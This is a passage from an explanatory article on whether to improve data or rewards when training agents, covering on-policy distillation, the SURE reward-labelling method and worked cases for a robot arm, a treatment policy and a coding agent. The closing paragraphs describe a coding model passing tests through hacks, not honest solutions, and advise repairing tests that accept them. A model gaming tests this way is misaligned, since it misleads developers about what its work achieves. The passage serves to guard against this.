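How much a model forgets can depend on whether it generated the training data itself. In the experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy described earlier, a model lost much more of its scientific ability when it trained on another model's responses than on its own. Reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own responses, which may help preserve its abilities. If so, a team could get part of this benefit by training the model to imitate a filtered set of its own responses.

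### Using both, and deciding what to label

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection combined these methods at scale to train its Beam model. After pre-training, Reflection trained the model further on data with checkable answers. For agentic tasks, it used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. It also trained separate expert models and merged them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates responses and learns from a teacher's predictions at each token. Like DAgger, this gives the student expert guidance in the states it reaches itself.

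Reflection reports that Beam's abilities kept improving with more computing power for reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. Such gains are possible when the starting model can already solve some of the tasks and a program can check the answers at little expense. Many teams instead have plenty of recordings but can afford expert scores for only a few.

Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, analyse where reward labels help most. They show that the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the recorded states and actions, and labelling cannot reduce it. The second depends on how uncertain the learned reward is in the states that the best policy visits, so uncertainty about the reward elsewhere does little harm.

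In the simplest version of their formula, each state has its own reward and a state with n labels has an uncertainty of 1/(n + 1). One more label reduces this by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which the formula multiplies by the share of time that the best policy spends in the state:

| State | Share of time under best policy | Labels so far | Value of one more label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the kitchen counter | 40% | 3 | 0.4 / 20 = 0.02 |
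| In the doorway | 10% | 0 | 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 |
| In a corner of the attic | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The next label should go to the doorway. The attic is just as uncertain, but labelling it wouldn't improve the policy. In practice nobody knows how the best policy would spend its time, so the SURE method estimates it from the policy trained on the labels so far. SURE chooses to label uncertain records from which the agent can reach states that currently seem valuable. In the paper's experiments, it performed nearly as well with few labels as full labelling did.

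The method depends on labels that reflect the true reward. If the people scoring the robot can't see whether the counter is clean, choosing records more cleverly won't correct their mistakes. The team would need to give the scorers better information, such as a photograph of the counter after wiping.

### Choosing for a robot, a treatment and a coding agent

The evidence so far suggests five questions for a team to ask before it decides where to work first:

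| Question | Work on the data first if | Work on the reward first if |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the demonstrators? | A faithful copy of them would be good enough | Their results are uneven, and the records include outcomes |
| What do the data and the starting model cover? | Good behaviour is missing or extremely rare | Good behaviour is present but mixed with bad |
| Where does the reward make mistakes? | Only on behaviour that the data can leave out | On behaviour that is already common in the data |
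| Must the agent exceed its demonstrators? | No | Yes, and someone can check the result |
| What does a trial cost? | Trials are slow or dangerous | Trials are quick and safe |

When priorities conflict, data coverage should usually come first, because neither a filter nor a better reward can select behaviour that never appears in the data. The next consideration is where the reward is wrong. Pessimism or a limit on departing from a base policy can keep an agent away from reward errors outside its data, but errors on recorded actions affect both filtering and offline learning.

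For the robot arm that wipes kitchen counters, effort is better spent on data, because people do the task well, the arm doesn't need to exceed them, and each attempt takes time and may break something. Demonstrations in more kitchens come first, then corrections from the points where the policy fails. The team still needs a reliable check of whether the counter is clean, to identify failed runs, but a detailed reward for every movement would add little. The balance shifts towards the reward if the company wants the arm to work faster than a person and has an accurate simulator, because human demonstrations don't show that speed and simulated trials are quick and break nothing.

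The choice is harder for a policy that recommends treatments. Doctors' results vary, and the policy is meant to do better than the average doctor, which favours using rewards. But letting it experiment freely on patients would be unsafe, so offline reinforcement learning with strong pessimism is the natural choice. The team should first check which doses each group of patients has received. If no patient with kidney disease received a low dose, the team cannot learn its effect on them from reward labels, and must either collect new data in a supervised trial or leave that decision to doctors.

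When the records cover the options, most of the effort should go into the reward. Suppose the reward scores a patient's blood test after one day, and some common treatments improve that test but cause harm a month later. Staying close to the recorded treatments won't prevent this mistake, because the harmful treatments are common in the records. Specialists could score a limited number of cases by their long-term outcome, starting with uncertain cases on the way to good results. The records should also include whatever led the doctor to choose the dose. If sicker patients received more of a drug and the data doesn't show how sick they were, the drug may look harmful when it isn't.

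For a coding agent, trials are easy to run, programs can check much of the work, and the developer may want solutions that its demonstrators couldn't write. These conditions favour putting effort into the reward, provided the starting model sometimes succeeds. Suppose the team runs 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and the model passes the tests regularly on 600 tasks, once or twice on 250, and never on 150. The 600 tasks it passes regularly are ready for reinforcement learning, but the 150 it never passes need demonstrations or easier versions of them, since more computing power would mostly produce more failures.

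The 250 tasks in the middle need the closest inspection, because when honest solutions are rare, hacks can outnumber them. The team should read the few solutions that passed, run them against tests the model couldn't see, and repair any test that accepted a hack before using the results. Otherwise reinforcement learning will reward the hacks, and filtering will keep them as demonstrations.
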